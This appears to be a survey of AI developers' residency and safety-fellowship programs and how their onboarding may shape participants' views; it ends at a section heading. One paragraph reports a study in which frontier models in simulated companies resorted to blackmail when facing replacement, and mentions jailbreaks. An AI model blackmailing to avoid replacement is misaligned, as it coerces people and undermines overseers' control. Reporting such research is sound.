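# Residencies, fellowships and cohort onboarding at frontier AI developers

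## The programs and the terms used to describe them

Since 2015, several companies that build the most capable AI systems have taken in outside researchers through fixed-term programs as well as ordinary hiring. Participants apply, usually in rounds with a deadline, and spend weeks or months on a research project under a mentor from the company. They then leave or move into a permanent job. Google announced an early program, the Google Brain Residency, in October 2015. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, closed applications for a residency aimed at professors, company founders and senior engineers. The programs in between vary considerably in length, intended entrants and whether participants count as employees.

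A *frontier AI developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A *residency* is a fixed-term, paid research placement, usually inside the company and often a route to a permanent job. A *safety fellowship* is a fixed-term, funded placement for research on AI safety, roughly the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. Company staff mentor the fellows, who are often not employees. A *cohort* is a group of people who start a program together, and *conversion* is a participant's move from the program to a permanent job at the sponsoring company.

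A *negotiated hire*, by comparison, is a researcher whom the company recruits individually, settling role, pay and start date case by case. An example is a professor who agrees in spring to lead a new team and starts alone in September after finishing the teaching year, unlike a graduate who starts on the same day as thirty others with the same stipend and end date.

Companies use "residency" and "fellow" loosely. Anthropic also calls a 12-week course for engineers at its customers and partners a "residency". *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (Millward, 2026) described the course as a way to build up those firms' own staff. Claude Corps fellows spend their year at nonprofits (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Corps*, 2026). Neither program is a research placement or a route into Anthropic.

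### Why anyone asks whether the programs change views

The early residencies taught machine learning (getting computers to learn from data), and it mattered little whether a resident's opinions changed along the way. Safety fellowships are different because of who applies. When Anthropic announced its first fellowship, it looked for people committed to, or at least interested in, making AI safe and beneficial, so some entrants come because AI worries them. If they stay on, they may later have to judge their employer, such as by deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release or whether a public claim about its safeguards is accurate.

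Fellows' projects already come close to such judgments. Anthropic credits one fellow with a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks. The method became a key component of the safeguards for models the company deployed under ASL-3, a stricter tier of precautions. Other fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, gave them email and sensitive information, and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. The jailbreak work helps a company argue that it can deploy a model, while findings like the blackmail result could count against deployment, and a researcher in this position has to be willing to report both.

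Such a researcher might finish the program less worried than before because they learned about precautions that outsiders cannot see, or because they spent months having lunch with people who might offer them a job. Alumni could also be less worried than other researchers without anyone having changed their mind. The company may have picked applicants who already half agreed with it, and the most worried may have declined the offer or left early. A difference between groups that comes from who entered or stayed is called a *selection effect*. A survey of contented alumni would produce much the same results in all of these cases.

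### The programs since 2015

Google's residency was a year of training, which Dean and Phillips (2017), in *Google Brain Residency Program*, described as a way to jumpstart a career in machine learning research. The first residents arrived in June 2016. Some came straight from a bachelor's degree and others had doctorates or years in industry, and their backgrounds ranged from physics to biology. After seven months, they had submitted 21 papers to conferences. The program later expanded under the broader name of Google AI Residency. Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*, reported that it began with 27 people, all in Mountain View, and had nearly 100 from nine locations by November 2019. Starting with the next cycle, residents could extend their 12 months to as many as 18.

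Meta ran a one-year residency that was more focused on preparing people for opportunities elsewhere. Meta AI (2022) described it as research training, typically for recent graduates, and encouraged applications from people who wanted more preparation before applying to graduate school. Of the 14 residents it profiled that year, ten had a doctoral place or hoped to apply for one, and none mentioned a job at Meta.

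OpenAI had run two mentorship programs, Scholars and Fellows, since 2018. In 2022 it replaced them with the OpenAI Residency, whose first cohort began that April. The new program moved away from coursework. Residents worked on active projects alongside OpenAI's teams for six months at full salary, with the stated goal of moving into a full-time role. OpenAI sought people who did not yet work on AI, either software engineers or researchers with a record in a field such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience.

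Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in late 2024, introducing the safety fellowship in its present form. It planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months, starting in March 2025, with each fellow producing a paper as first or joint first author. The program was meant for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research but did not know how. More than 200 fellows have since taken part, and over a third of past fellows later joined the company. The term is now four months, and Anthropic starts several cohorts a year. It recruited for both May and July 2026 in a single call, and the next group begins in January 2027.

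The subject matter has widened too. USC Viterbi's *Apply today anthropic fellows program* (2026), a notice to engineering students, lists tracks in safety, security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding desired outputs), and economics and policy. Readers of fellows' testimony could fairly assume in 2025 that an Anthropic fellow had come to work on safety, but by late 2026 they need to check which track the fellow was in.

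OpenAI returned to fellowships in April 2026, when it announced a pilot called the OpenAI Safety Fellowship (OpenAI, 2026). The program runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 and takes external researchers, engineers and practitioners. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and a cohort of peers but no access to the company's internal systems. Each fellow is expected to produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

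In autumn 2026 Anthropic added two programs for people further along in their careers. The first reached law professors through a blog post, *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic* (Crawford, 2026). Anthropic's job advertisement, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, invites philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy researchers, normally those who have finished or nearly finished a doctorate, to spend four months testing and improving how well Claude reasons in their field. A philosopher might write hard cases in ethics, and an economist might write modelling problems with known answers. AI safety is one of the intended subjects, but much of the work concerns the model's capabilities, so the program fits the definition of a safety fellowship only loosely.

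The second is the Anthropic Residency. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of entry routes into the field, listed it as a new entry on November 4. Anthropic describes it as the fellowship adapted for established technical leaders who want to move into full-time AI safety work. They don't need a background in machine learning. They state a preference for six weeks, three months or six months, and the company tries to arrange a start date that suits them. It is the closest of these programs to a negotiated hire because so much is arranged individually.

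| Sponsor and program | First cohort | Length | Intended entrants | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain Residency, later Google AI Residency | June 2016 (announced October 2015) | 12 months, later extendable to 18 | People starting out in machine learning research, from new graduates to PhDs | Nearly 100 residents in November 2019 |
| OpenAI Scholars and Fellows | 2018 | Not given | Newcomers to AI research | Replaced by the OpenAI Residency in 2022 |
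| Meta AI Residency | 2021 or earlier | One year | Mostly recent bachelor's and master's graduates | Open for 2023 applications in October 2022 |
| OpenAI Residency | April 2022 | Six months | Engineers and researchers from outside AI | Launched in 2022; later state uncertain |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | March 2025 (announced late 2024) | Six months, now four | At first mid-career professionals moving into safety; now several tracks | Running; next cohort January 2027 |
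| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 | Just under five months | External researchers, engineers and practitioners | First cohort under way until February 5, 2027 |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | January 2027 | Four months | Philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers, policy researchers | Applications closed October 28, 2026 |
| Anthropic Residency | Individual start dates | Six weeks, three months or six months | Professors, technical founders, staff-level engineers | Applications closed November 22, 2026 |

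Only OpenAI's Scholars and Fellows programs, which were replaced, have a firm end date. Google's residency was still growing in late 2019 and Meta was still recruiting in late 2022, but it is uncertain whether or when either program ended. Microsoft also ran a residency. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers do not appear in the table, but this is not evidence that they lack such programs.

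### Six pairs of tactics

Whether a company can change newcomers by the way it receives them is an old question in the study of organizations. John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein, two researchers at MIT's business school, worked out an influential answer. Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, began it as a working paper, and it came out as a book chapter in 1979. Socialization, in their sense, is the process by which a newcomer picks up the norms, values and expected behavior of a workplace. *Socialization tactics* are the ways an organization structures that early experience, deliberately or by habit. The 1979 version has six pairs of opposites:

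- **Collective or individual:** newcomers go through the experience together or singly. Army recruits train as a platoon, while a carpenter's apprentice learns alone beside one master.
- **Formal or informal:** the organization sets newcomers apart for training, or puts them straight to work. A police cadet attends an academy; a new waiter learns during the Friday dinner service.
- **Sequential or random:** the steps toward the full role are known, or they are not. A trainee surgeon passes through recognized stages. The new manager of a small firm gets whatever task comes up next.
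- **Fixed or variable:** the timetable for moving on is known, or it is left open. A pupil knows that the school year ends in June, whereas an assistant whose boss promises promotion "when you're ready" knows very little.
- **Serial or disjunctive:** an experienced person in the same role shows the newcomer how to do it, or there is no such person. A nurse shadows the colleague who is about to retire. A town's first climate officer has nobody to copy.
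- **Investiture or divestiture:** the organization confirms who the newcomer already is, or strips some of that away. A restaurant hires a known chef to cook that chef's own dishes, but a monastery gives a novice new clothes and a new name.

*Socialization practices and their consequences* (Epstein, 1983), a study of engineers at a computer firm, describes what Van Maanen and Schein expected from each socialization tactic. It includes a seventh pair of tactics, tournament or contest, which concerns whether one early failure permanently counts against a person. Later research mostly uses the other six pairs.

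Workplaces always combine tactics. A fellowship can begin with a shared orientation week, which is collective and formal, and continue with months of one-to-one work under a mentor, which is individual and largely informal. Each part of a program therefore needs to be classified separately, and the label "cohort program" only identifies the program as collective rather than individual.

### Custodial and innovative orientation

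The theory's main outcome is the newcomer's stance toward the job. A newcomer with a *custodial orientation* accepts the role, its methods and its aims as they are. A newcomer with an *innovative orientation* is ready to change how the role is done or what it is for.

Either half of that last definition can occur without the other, and Van Maanen and Schein gave them separate names. Content innovation changes a role's methods but keeps its purpose, while role innovation reconsiders the purpose itself. For example, a safety researcher who invents a much better test for dangerous behavior in a model but never asks whether the company should be training that model is highly innovative about content and custodial about the role. Clever papers by fellows are therefore weak evidence of the kind of independence that would matter in judging an employer.

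In earlier work, as Epstein recounts it, Schein described three possible responses to socialization. The conformist accepts all of an organization's norms, the rebel rejects them all, and the creative individualist accepts the pivotal ones, those the organization cannot do without, while keeping some personal values. Only the creative individualist counts as innovative, so a fellow who walked out in protest would be a rebel and would score at the non-innovative end of the scale, as would the most obedient colleague. The scale also does not measure beliefs about AI, so someone could become thoroughly custodial about a job and remain as frightened of the technology as on the first day.

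### Where the predictions conflict

Epstein explains most of Van Maanen and Schein's predictions through anxiety. A newcomer who knows exactly what to do feels no anxiety and does it. A newcomer who is very uncertain either conforms to feel safe or rebels. Newcomers innovate when they are moderately uncertain, because some ambiguity leaves room to experiment. Formal training, known stages and role models all remove ambiguity, so they should produce custodial newcomers, who accept the role as it is.

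In a 1986 paper in the *Academy of Management Journal*, Gareth Jones simplified the scheme by grouping collective, formal, sequential, fixed, serial and investiture tactics as *institutionalized* (structured and shared) and their opposites as *individualized* (unstructured and applied to one newcomer at a time). Institutionalized tactics give newcomers information and reduce their uncertainty, which on Jones's account encourages them to take the role as given. Individualized tactics leave gaps that newcomers have to fill, so they become more innovative. Jones thus applied one rule to all six pairs, which reversed the earlier prediction for two of them.

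| Pair | Van Maanen and Schein, as Epstein gives them | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Collective / individual | Custodial / depends on who does the training | Custodial / innovative |
| Formal / informal | Custodial / depends on who does the training | Custodial / innovative |
| Sequential / random | Custodial / innovative | Custodial / innovative |
| **Fixed / variable** | **Innovative / custodial** | **Custodial / innovative** |
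| Serial / disjunctive | Custodial / innovative | Custodial / innovative |
| **Investiture / divestiture** | **Innovative / custodial** | **Custodial / innovative** |

Jones disagrees with Van Maanen and Schein about how an open timetable affects newcomers. Van Maanen and Schein argue that employees who do not know when the next step will come grow anxious, watch whoever controls it, and conform because that is safer. Jones argues that the same timetable lacks structure and so leaves newcomers free to improvise. On identity, Van Maanen and Schein reason that people whom the organization accepts as they are will keep their own ideas and use them. Jones in effect replies that a warm welcome gives newcomers little reason to question the organization.

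Both disputed pairs matter for AI programs. An Anthropic fellow's timetable is fixed in one respect and variable in another, because the fellow knows the end date from the first day but not whether a job offer will follow. The Anthropic Residency is close to pure investiture, because the company tells senior applicants that they often already excel at the skills it says matter most, framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing. Van Maanen and Schein would expect that reception to keep a resident independent-minded, while Jones would expect it to make the resident more accepting, so there is no agreed prediction to test.

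Evidence from Epstein's own study weakly favors Jones on one of the two pairs. Interviews with 13 supervisors supported six of seven hypotheses drawn from Van Maanen and Schein. The exception was the hypothesis about fixed or variable timetables. The firm had no set timetable for promotion, yet its engineers were known for innovation. Epstein's explanation was that an open timetable need not make people anxious in a fast-growing technology company. Frontier AI developers are also fast-growing technology companies, but a fellow with four months of funding may have more to be anxious about than a permanent engineer waiting for promotion.

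## Starting as a group or one at a time

A researcher who starts alone has to learn nearly everything about the company from people who already work there, while one who starts in a group can also compare notes with other newcomers. Google and Anthropic have mostly started researchers in groups. OpenAI's residency also began with group starts but later dropped them.

### Google's first month

According to Joe Antognini, who joined the second cohort of the Google Brain Residency, about 30 residents began together. They had two days of company orientation, then about three weeks of resident orientation that included a mini-project and a deep learning course, before starting research.

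That first month was collective, because the residents went through it together, and formal, because Google trained them before putting them to work. It was also sequential and fixed, since the steps came in a set order and took a set time. Only the mini-project is hard to classify. It looks informal because residents were practicing research, but they did it among other learners and before joining a real project, which makes it closer to a police cadet's exercise than to a new waiter's first dinner service.

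Van Maanen and Schein thought that formal training shaped attitudes as well as skills. In Epstein's summary, an organization that sets newcomers apart mainly teaches them the right attitudes and what they may and may not do, while newcomers who go straight to work mainly learn how to act in the role. If so, Google would have taught its norms most explicitly in the two days of company orientation. The three weeks of deep learning training probably taught residents more about the subject than about the company.

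The group phase filled only about a fifteenth of Google's 12-month residency. Residents spent the other eleven months doing research under mentors, which is individual and largely informal. Research also has no predictable sequence of steps, because an experiment may fail within a week or lead to six more months of work. The word "collective" therefore describes the start of the program better than the rest of the year.

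### OpenAI's move to rolling starts

OpenAI's six-month Scholars program combined a curriculum with individual research projects. Christina Kim, a software engineer who joined the company through the program, described it in a recorded discussion, OpenAI's *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024). She learned alongside about eight peers and valued being around people who had the same trouble getting up to speed and fixing their code. But the scholars worked apart from the company's teams, which Kim found somewhat isolating and thought was one reason OpenAI replaced the program.

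The residency that followed in 2022 put newcomers on team projects from the outset, though for a while they still started together. Brydon Eastman, a mathematician who completed the residency, said that everyone in his cohort began on the same day. His manager gave him a huge reading list when he arrived. The whole group could discuss a scholar's curriculum over lunch, but one manager's reading list may be of no use to a resident on another team.

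By May 2024 OpenAI had stopped bringing residents in as cohorts. Jacqueline Hehir, who managed the program, said at an information session that summer, which OpenAI (2025) later posted, that research teams' hiring needs changed too quickly for fixed start dates and that the dates limited which candidates the company could recruit. For example, a team that discovers in February that it needs someone with a physics background gains little from a cohort that starts in September, because by then the project may have changed direction and the candidate may have taken another job.

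Hehir expected to hire slightly more than 30 residents in 2024, with arrivals from January to October and none during the holiday season. That averages about three a month, but arrivals were probably less even, because OpenAI advertised mainly in March and October and wanted people who could start 60 to 100 days later. OpenAI had 10 to 20 residents at any one time, so a new resident had peers, but those peers could be anywhere from their first week to their last month.

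After arriving, residents followed a fairly regular timetable. Each worked closely with a mentor for the first 60 to 90 days, beginning with a starter project. The resident then took on a larger project that mattered to the team, gave a midterm presentation halfway through the six months, and gave a final presentation at the end. Eastman said that by around the third month, colleagues were usually treating residents as full-time employees.

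Residents joined OpenAI individually and informally, but their timetable was fixed and broadly sequential. The work itself could be unpredictable. Eastman recalled deadlines moving forward without warning, and people dropping promising projects because someone elsewhere in the company had made them less important. He also said that OpenAI spelled out the performance it expected by the end. A resident could therefore know the date of the final presentation and the standard to reach, but not which project they would be working on two weeks later.

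This mixture of an individualized start and an institutionalized calendar fits neither of Jones's labels. A study that gave the whole program one score would hide the difference.

OpenAI has since gone back to a common start date for its Safety Fellowship. This is consistent with Hehir's reasons for abandoning cohorts in the residency. Residents filled openings on particular teams, so a fixed date could leave a team short of staff. Safety fellows are external and no team has to wait for them to continue its work, so a common date is much less disruptive. Staffing needs may therefore explain the choice between cohorts and rolling entry better than any theory of how to shape newcomers.

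### Anthropic's cohorts and the changing length of the fellowship

When Anthropic announced the Fellows Program in 2024, it expected any later cohorts to start on a rolling basis, but it has kept starting people in groups. In its recent advertisements, "rolling" refers to applications. By March 2026, for instance, Anthropic was accepting applications at any time for cohorts with set starting months. OpenAI's residency, by contrast, had rolling start dates.

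| Cohort | Length on offer |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Six months |
| October 2025 | About two months, with a possible four more |
| May and July 2026 | Four months, with a possible extension |
| Late September or October 2026 | Four months |
| January 2027 | Four months |

Anthropic cut the guaranteed fellowship term from six months to about two for the October 2025 cohort, and later raised it to four. Whether fellows in that cohort could stay another four months depended on how well the collaboration was going. Anthropic planned to decide on extensions in mid-December, and extended fellowships would end in mid-to-late April.

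A fellow who began in mid-October 2025 had about eight weeks before Anthropic's decision. For someone trying to do independent work, an ambitious experiment that needed ten weeks to show any results would have been risky, while a small extension of the mentor's previous paper would have been safer. Van Maanen and Schein's argument about open timetables applies here because fellows knew the date of the decision but not the outcome, and had good reason to care what the mentor thought. The four-month term postpones this problem and gives a slow project more time to produce results.

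Anthropic's posting describes the first week only briefly. In October 2025, that week consisted of matching fellows with mentors and projects through several project discussion sessions and follow-up conversations. Fellows who planned to start full-time work later still had to be available for several hours of matching in October, so people with different start dates went through part of the opening together. The posting mentions no introductory course like Google's, and Anthropic asked applicants to arrive with strong programming skills.

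Other group activities continue after the first week. In 2025 Anthropic advertised for someone to run the program, whose duties would include arranging Q&As, talks, social events and research discussions for fellows. The original announcement, reproduced in *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, also promised a group chat for fellows and mentors. Anthropic's fellows appear to have less shared training at the beginning than Google's second cohort, and more shared events during the term. A fellow working on an individual project might learn at one of these events that someone else's experiment has been failing for the same reason as their own.

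The program has also far outgrown its pilot. Anthropic counts more than 200 participants. If they all came from the four or five cohorts in the table that had begun by late 2026, the average cohort would have had 40 to 50 people. This estimate is rough because there may have been other intakes, but it suggests that being in a cohort is now a different experience than it was in March 2025. Twelve people can all know one another by the end of the first week, but 50 will probably divide by research area or city, and a fellow's peer group may be the five who work on the same kind of problem.

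More frequent intakes also mean that cohorts overlap. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a June 2026 careers article from Built In, gave a start date of late September or October for that autumn's cohort, only two or three months after the July start. Fellows who arrived in July would have found the May cohort about halfway through its four months, so they would have had both peers at their own stage and slightly more experienced fellows who could tell them how the program worked. USC Viterbi told students that the January 2027 start date might be somewhat flexible, though far less so than in the Anthropic Residency, where start dates are individual.

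### What rolling entry takes away

Hehir said OpenAI's later residents could turn to a community of current and former residents. Some of the former residents had become mentors, and they could tell a newcomer that they remembered being anxious about a bad result. She also said that residents did not compete with one another for permanent jobs, which removed one reason to hide their difficulties.

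Rolling entry leaves newcomers without a group at the same stage, which makes it harder for them to interpret their own difficulties. If all nine members of a Scholars cohort are behind in the fourth week, they can reasonably conclude that the schedule is too tight. A resident who falls behind alone, while colleagues seem to be managing, may well blame themselves. Doubts about the company could also be harder to check. A cohort member who finds a claim in a safety report unconvincing can ask fellow newcomers whether they agree, but a lone newcomer has to ask colleagues who may have helped write the report.

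Starting in a group also makes it easier to make friends. Hart Andrin, a resident in 2023 who still arrived with others, said some of them became his closest friends in the city and they later traveled to New Zealand together. Residents who start alone have to look for friends themselves. Andrin advised newcomers to arrange coffee with people on other teams, because it was easy to focus on one's own work and miss what else was going on. That advice is harder for a shy person to follow in an unfamiliar city.

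On the other hand, a resident who starts alone has a stronger reason to get to know permanent staff. At the information session, the host, an OpenAI employee, said she had passed Andrin in the halls and assumed he was a full-time member of his team. When informal socialization works this well, it probably helps residents learn the job quickly. It also means that most of what they hear about the company comes from people who have chosen to stay there.

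### Whether cohorts spread company norms or buffer against them

One reading is that cohorts make it easier for a company to pass on its norms. Everyone hears the same explanation in the same week, when they know least about the company, and they then repeat it to one another. If a speaker at orientation says that the company releases powerful models because less careful competitors would otherwise set the pace, members of the cohort can repeat that answer when one of them later raises a doubt. Epstein's summary of Van Maanen and Schein supports this reading, since it describes how newcomers who feel they are "in the same boat" develop a common view of their situation, and how the group leaves little room for anyone to depart from it.

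Some survey evidence also supports this. In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Graduates who reported more institutionalized tactics made fewer attempts to change their roles, identified more strongly with their employers, and were less stressed and less inclined to leave. The first survey came at four months, the full length of a current Anthropic fellowship. But the study relied on graduates' own reports. It also combined all six tactics into one measure, so the results could come mainly from clear career stages or helpful role models, with the group start contributing very little.

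A cohort could instead protect newcomers from company norms, as Van Maanen and Schein also recognized. Newcomers who spend time apart from existing members may develop a group identity and resist the organization together. For example, 40 safety fellows might all arrive worried that AI companies are moving too fast. Each might hear reassuring arguments from a mentor during the day, then discuss with the other fellows in the evening which ones hold up. A fellow who remained unconvinced would not be alone, and would be less likely to mistake disagreement for a failure to understand.

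This protection works only if the group already has a view of its own. Safety fellows plausibly do, because Anthropic has asked for applicants motivated to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI's residents came from outside AI, and Hehir said the program had even hired professional poker players. Many of them may have had no settled opinion about how a frontier AI developer should behave. A cohort could also protect the company's own view, if applicants were already sympathetic to it when they arrived.

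People who start alone can lose their independence too. Epstein explains that if the people who train them all think alike, the newcomers will come to resemble one another even if they never meet as a group. Rolling entry may strengthen this effect because most of a new resident's peers have been there longer and have already picked up the company's habits. These peers act partly as role models, and the use of role models is one of the tactics that Jones, like Van Maanen and Schein, calls custodial.

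The accounts from OpenAI fit a limited version of this. Andrin said he had changed most in "scrappiness", meaning getting past obstacles quickly without waiting to understand everything. He had started with a group, but he attributed the change to a company culture in which he saw others working that way. Kim and Andrin both spoke warmly of their peers' help and friendship, but neither described a group that defended a different view of AI or of OpenAI.

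The norm-spreading reading therefore has somewhat better support, mostly from ordinary workplaces. The protective reading is plausible, but there is no clear example of it from these programs. OpenAI's change of policy could in principle have tested both readings, because it changed how residents started while keeping the residency's length and intended entrants the same. A comparison of residents from before and after would still have been hard to interpret, because the company was growing quickly and the later residents were more likely to have a former resident as a mentor.

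## Employment status, workplace and access to the company

What a newcomer learns about a company also depends on where they work and who employs them. An OpenAI resident in 2024 was on the company's payroll and worked among its permanent staff. An Anthropic fellow in late 2025 was on another firm's payroll, usually worked in a shared office in Berkeley or London, and used publicly available models. The resident saw far more of the company than the fellow did and often knew more about what there was to criticize, but had more to lose by criticizing it.

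### OpenAI's residents as employees

Hehir said at the 2024 information session that OpenAI employed residents like full-time staff. They received a salary of $210,000 a year, or about $105,000 for the six-month residency, with health benefits and a 401(k), an American workplace retirement plan. Residents worked in the San Francisco office from Monday to Wednesday and remotely on Thursday and Friday.

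Residents worked in the office three days a week, where they learned a lot informally about how the company worked. Andrin described colleagues who got an exciting result and rushed to tell whoever was sitting nearby. A resident who sees this every week soon learns which results people get excited about. For example, colleagues might gather to hear about a higher score on a math test but not about a careful negative result, a difference that an orientation talk wouldn't mention.

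The host who had taken Andrin for a permanent employee managed the company's community forum and did not work in research. Her mistake is therefore better evidence that residents had no visible mark of lower status than that their teams trusted them as much as they trusted permanent employees. Andrin gave slightly stronger evidence of that trust when he said people outside his team assumed he was permanent because of the responsibility he had.

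OpenAI also asked residents to set aside their other commitments. Students could not stay enrolled, and academics had to take formal leave. The company paid for visa applications and offered a relocation bonus, but it would not start the green card (permanent residence) process until a resident moved into a permanent job.

These arrangements affect how much someone stands to lose by falling out with the company. A resident who has given up a job in another country, and whose right to stay in the United States depends on OpenAI, has much more reason to keep quiet about a doubt than a professor on leave who has a post to go back to.

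### Anthropic's fellows as outside collaborators

When Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024, it said that fellows would not officially be employees. They would work full-time with Anthropic researchers from workspaces shared with other safety researchers, and would have regular chances to visit the company's offices. Anthropic was also open to fellows who had coursework to finish, provided they could spend 40 hours a week on research.

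In an August 2025 advertisement for American applicants, Anthropic called its fellows program an external collaboration and said that a third-party "talent partner" would employ the fellows. This arrangement uses an *employer of record*, a firm that hires someone on paper and handles payroll and benefits while another organization directs the work. Fellows could get medical insurance and a retirement plan this way without joining Anthropic's staff.

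Fellows also spend much less time around the company. *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program* described an original plan of weekly research meetings with mentors and conversations on Slack. If each meeting lasts an hour, a four-month fellowship includes about 17 hours of meetings, less than an OpenAI resident spent in the office in one week. Mentors also visit the shared workspaces, which adds to the contact time, but a fellow who works remotely from Canada may hardly meet anyone from Anthropic in person.

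Fellows are also limited in what they can use. They work mostly with open models, which anyone can download and examine, and with public APIs, which let a customer's program send prompts to a company's model and receive answers. An API returns a model's answers but reveals very little of what happens inside it, so fellows who want to study a model's inner workings need an open one. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, for instance, worked with Anthropic mentors on tools for tracing the steps a model takes toward an answer. The tools they released work on a set of models that other researchers can also study.

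Anyone with access to the same public models can rerun a fellow's experiments to check the findings, whether or not they are favorable to Anthropic. But a fellow with only public access cannot answer many of the questions that matter most in judging a developer. For example, the fellow can show that a released model resorts to blackmail in a simulated office, but cannot find out whether the company saw this before release or how long it spent trying to fix it.

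Anthropic has slightly relaxed its limits on fellows' access to internal systems. In 2024 it said that all projects would use public APIs and open models, but by January 2026 it was telling applicants that fellows would "primarily" use external infrastructure. The number of fellows who have had access to internal systems is not public.

### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and the criticism of its launch

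OpenAI's Safety Fellowship follows the same outside model. It offers a stipend of $3,850 a week and up to about $15,000 a month for computing, according to Scholars World, a Nigerian scholarship site that reproduced the application details. Anthropic offered its fellows the same amounts in 2026. OpenAI can support fellows' visas through several routes, while Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows. OpenAI also lets fellows work remotely, though it prefers Berkeley because they can meet their mentors there.

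OpenAI said in its announcement that the program was meant to support independent safety and alignment research and develop the next generation of talent. It posted the news on social media at 12:12 p.m. on April 6, 2026, hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings. Farrow pointed out the timing on social media.

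The timing alone is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. The company must have lined up mentors, a workspace and an application form well before that morning. It could still have chosen the day, since the journalists had asked to speak to its safety researchers, so it presumably knew an article was coming.

Critics can make a better case from OpenAI's record over the previous three years. In mid-2023 it announced a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but dissolved it in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He is now on Anthropic's list of potential mentors for fellows. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October. In February 2026, two months before it announced the fellowship,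 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web described as superalignment's successor.

The Next Web complained that the fellowship has researchers study safety questions from outside the company and does nothing to rebuild safety work inside it. That is a fair description of the program, since a fellow with no internal access cannot test a model before its release or ask why a release date moved forward. But OpenAI did not present the fellowship as a replacement for its own teams, and it still had safety and alignment staff. Scholars World listed 16 of them as possible mentors. The fellowship could reasonably add to their work, but it would be a poor substitute for it.

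### Constellation and the people who work there

OpenAI's fellows can work at Constellation, a Berkeley nonprofit that has also hosted Anthropic's fellows. For Anthropic's 2026 safety cohorts, Constellation managed applications and interviews and ran the Berkeley workspace. OpenAI directs applicants' questions to an address at Constellation, and Constellation's research managers support both companies' fellows.

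Constellation believes that advanced AI could bring great prosperity but also global catastrophe, including a permanent loss of human control, mass deaths or extinction, and authoritarian regimes that nobody can remove. It tries to reduce these risks by placing people in jobs across the field, helping founders start organizations and existing organizations grow, and bringing people together.

Constellation's workspace serves many more people than any one cohort. The nonprofit's *Site Operations Lead*, a job advertisement, describes a workspace on five floors of an office building in downtown Berkeley. A later advertisement, *Senior Business Operations Generalist*, says more than 250 people use it each week. Constellation's website carries praise for the workspace from people at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be untrustworthy; Epoch AI, which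 measures AI progress; and the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts. It also quotes a mathematics professor at Cornell. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said that every lunch there led to rich discussions about AI's future.

A fellow based at Constellation probably has lunch more often with people from other organizations than with anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI. Those people's influence on the fellow is partly deliberate, because Constellation advertises itself as good at "rapidly inspiring, orienting, and connecting people who are newer to the field". In Van Maanen and Schein's terms, a fellow is a newcomer to two groups at once, the sponsoring company and the safety community, and the safety community may have more time each day to influence the fellow.

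This makes it harder to tell what changed a participant's mind. Suppose an engineer arrives thinking that talk of human extinction is far-fetched, spends four months among people who have devoted their careers to the risk, and leaves worried. Surveys before and after would show a change during an Anthropic program, even though Anthropic's staff might have had little to do with it.

The same engineer could also become more comfortable with working for a frontier AI developer. Constellation runs its own Astra Fellowship in the building, and more than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Their employers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Redwood Research and government institutes in the United States and Britain. Even in a community that worries a great deal about AI, a job at Anthropic can seem like an ordinary next step when some of your friends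 go there and others go to a nonprofit.

Constellation is also not an entirely neutral place to raise a complaint. It calls itself independent, but it has recruited for one sponsor and supports the fellows of two. Henry Sleight, who works on special projects there, was once an Astra fellow under Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and appears on its list of fellowship mentors. Connections like this help new fellows get good advice quickly, but they also mean that a fellow who complains about a mentor to someone in the building could be talking to that mentor's friend.

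Some of Anthropic's fellows may soon have less to do with Constellation. In spring 2026, Anthropic sent applicants for its economics and policy track to Constellation's application portal. For the track's January 2027 cohort, Anthropic is taking applications itself and offering shared workspaces in San Francisco, where it is headquartered. It is unclear whether these workspaces are separate from the company's own offices, or whether other tracks will make the same changes. If they do, fellows will be closer to Anthropic's staff but farther from the community in Berkeley.

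MATS, an educational nonprofit, runs a fellowship that is separate from the companies. Its autumn 2026 fellowship ran for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. Fellows received $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and $8,000 a month for computing. Someone with an Anthropic mentor could have peers with mentors at OpenAI or at no company. This should weaken the influence of any one company's norms. The effect is smaller for a fellow who hopes to work for the mentor's employer, because that fellow still wants the mentor's good opinion.

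### The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship as a middle case

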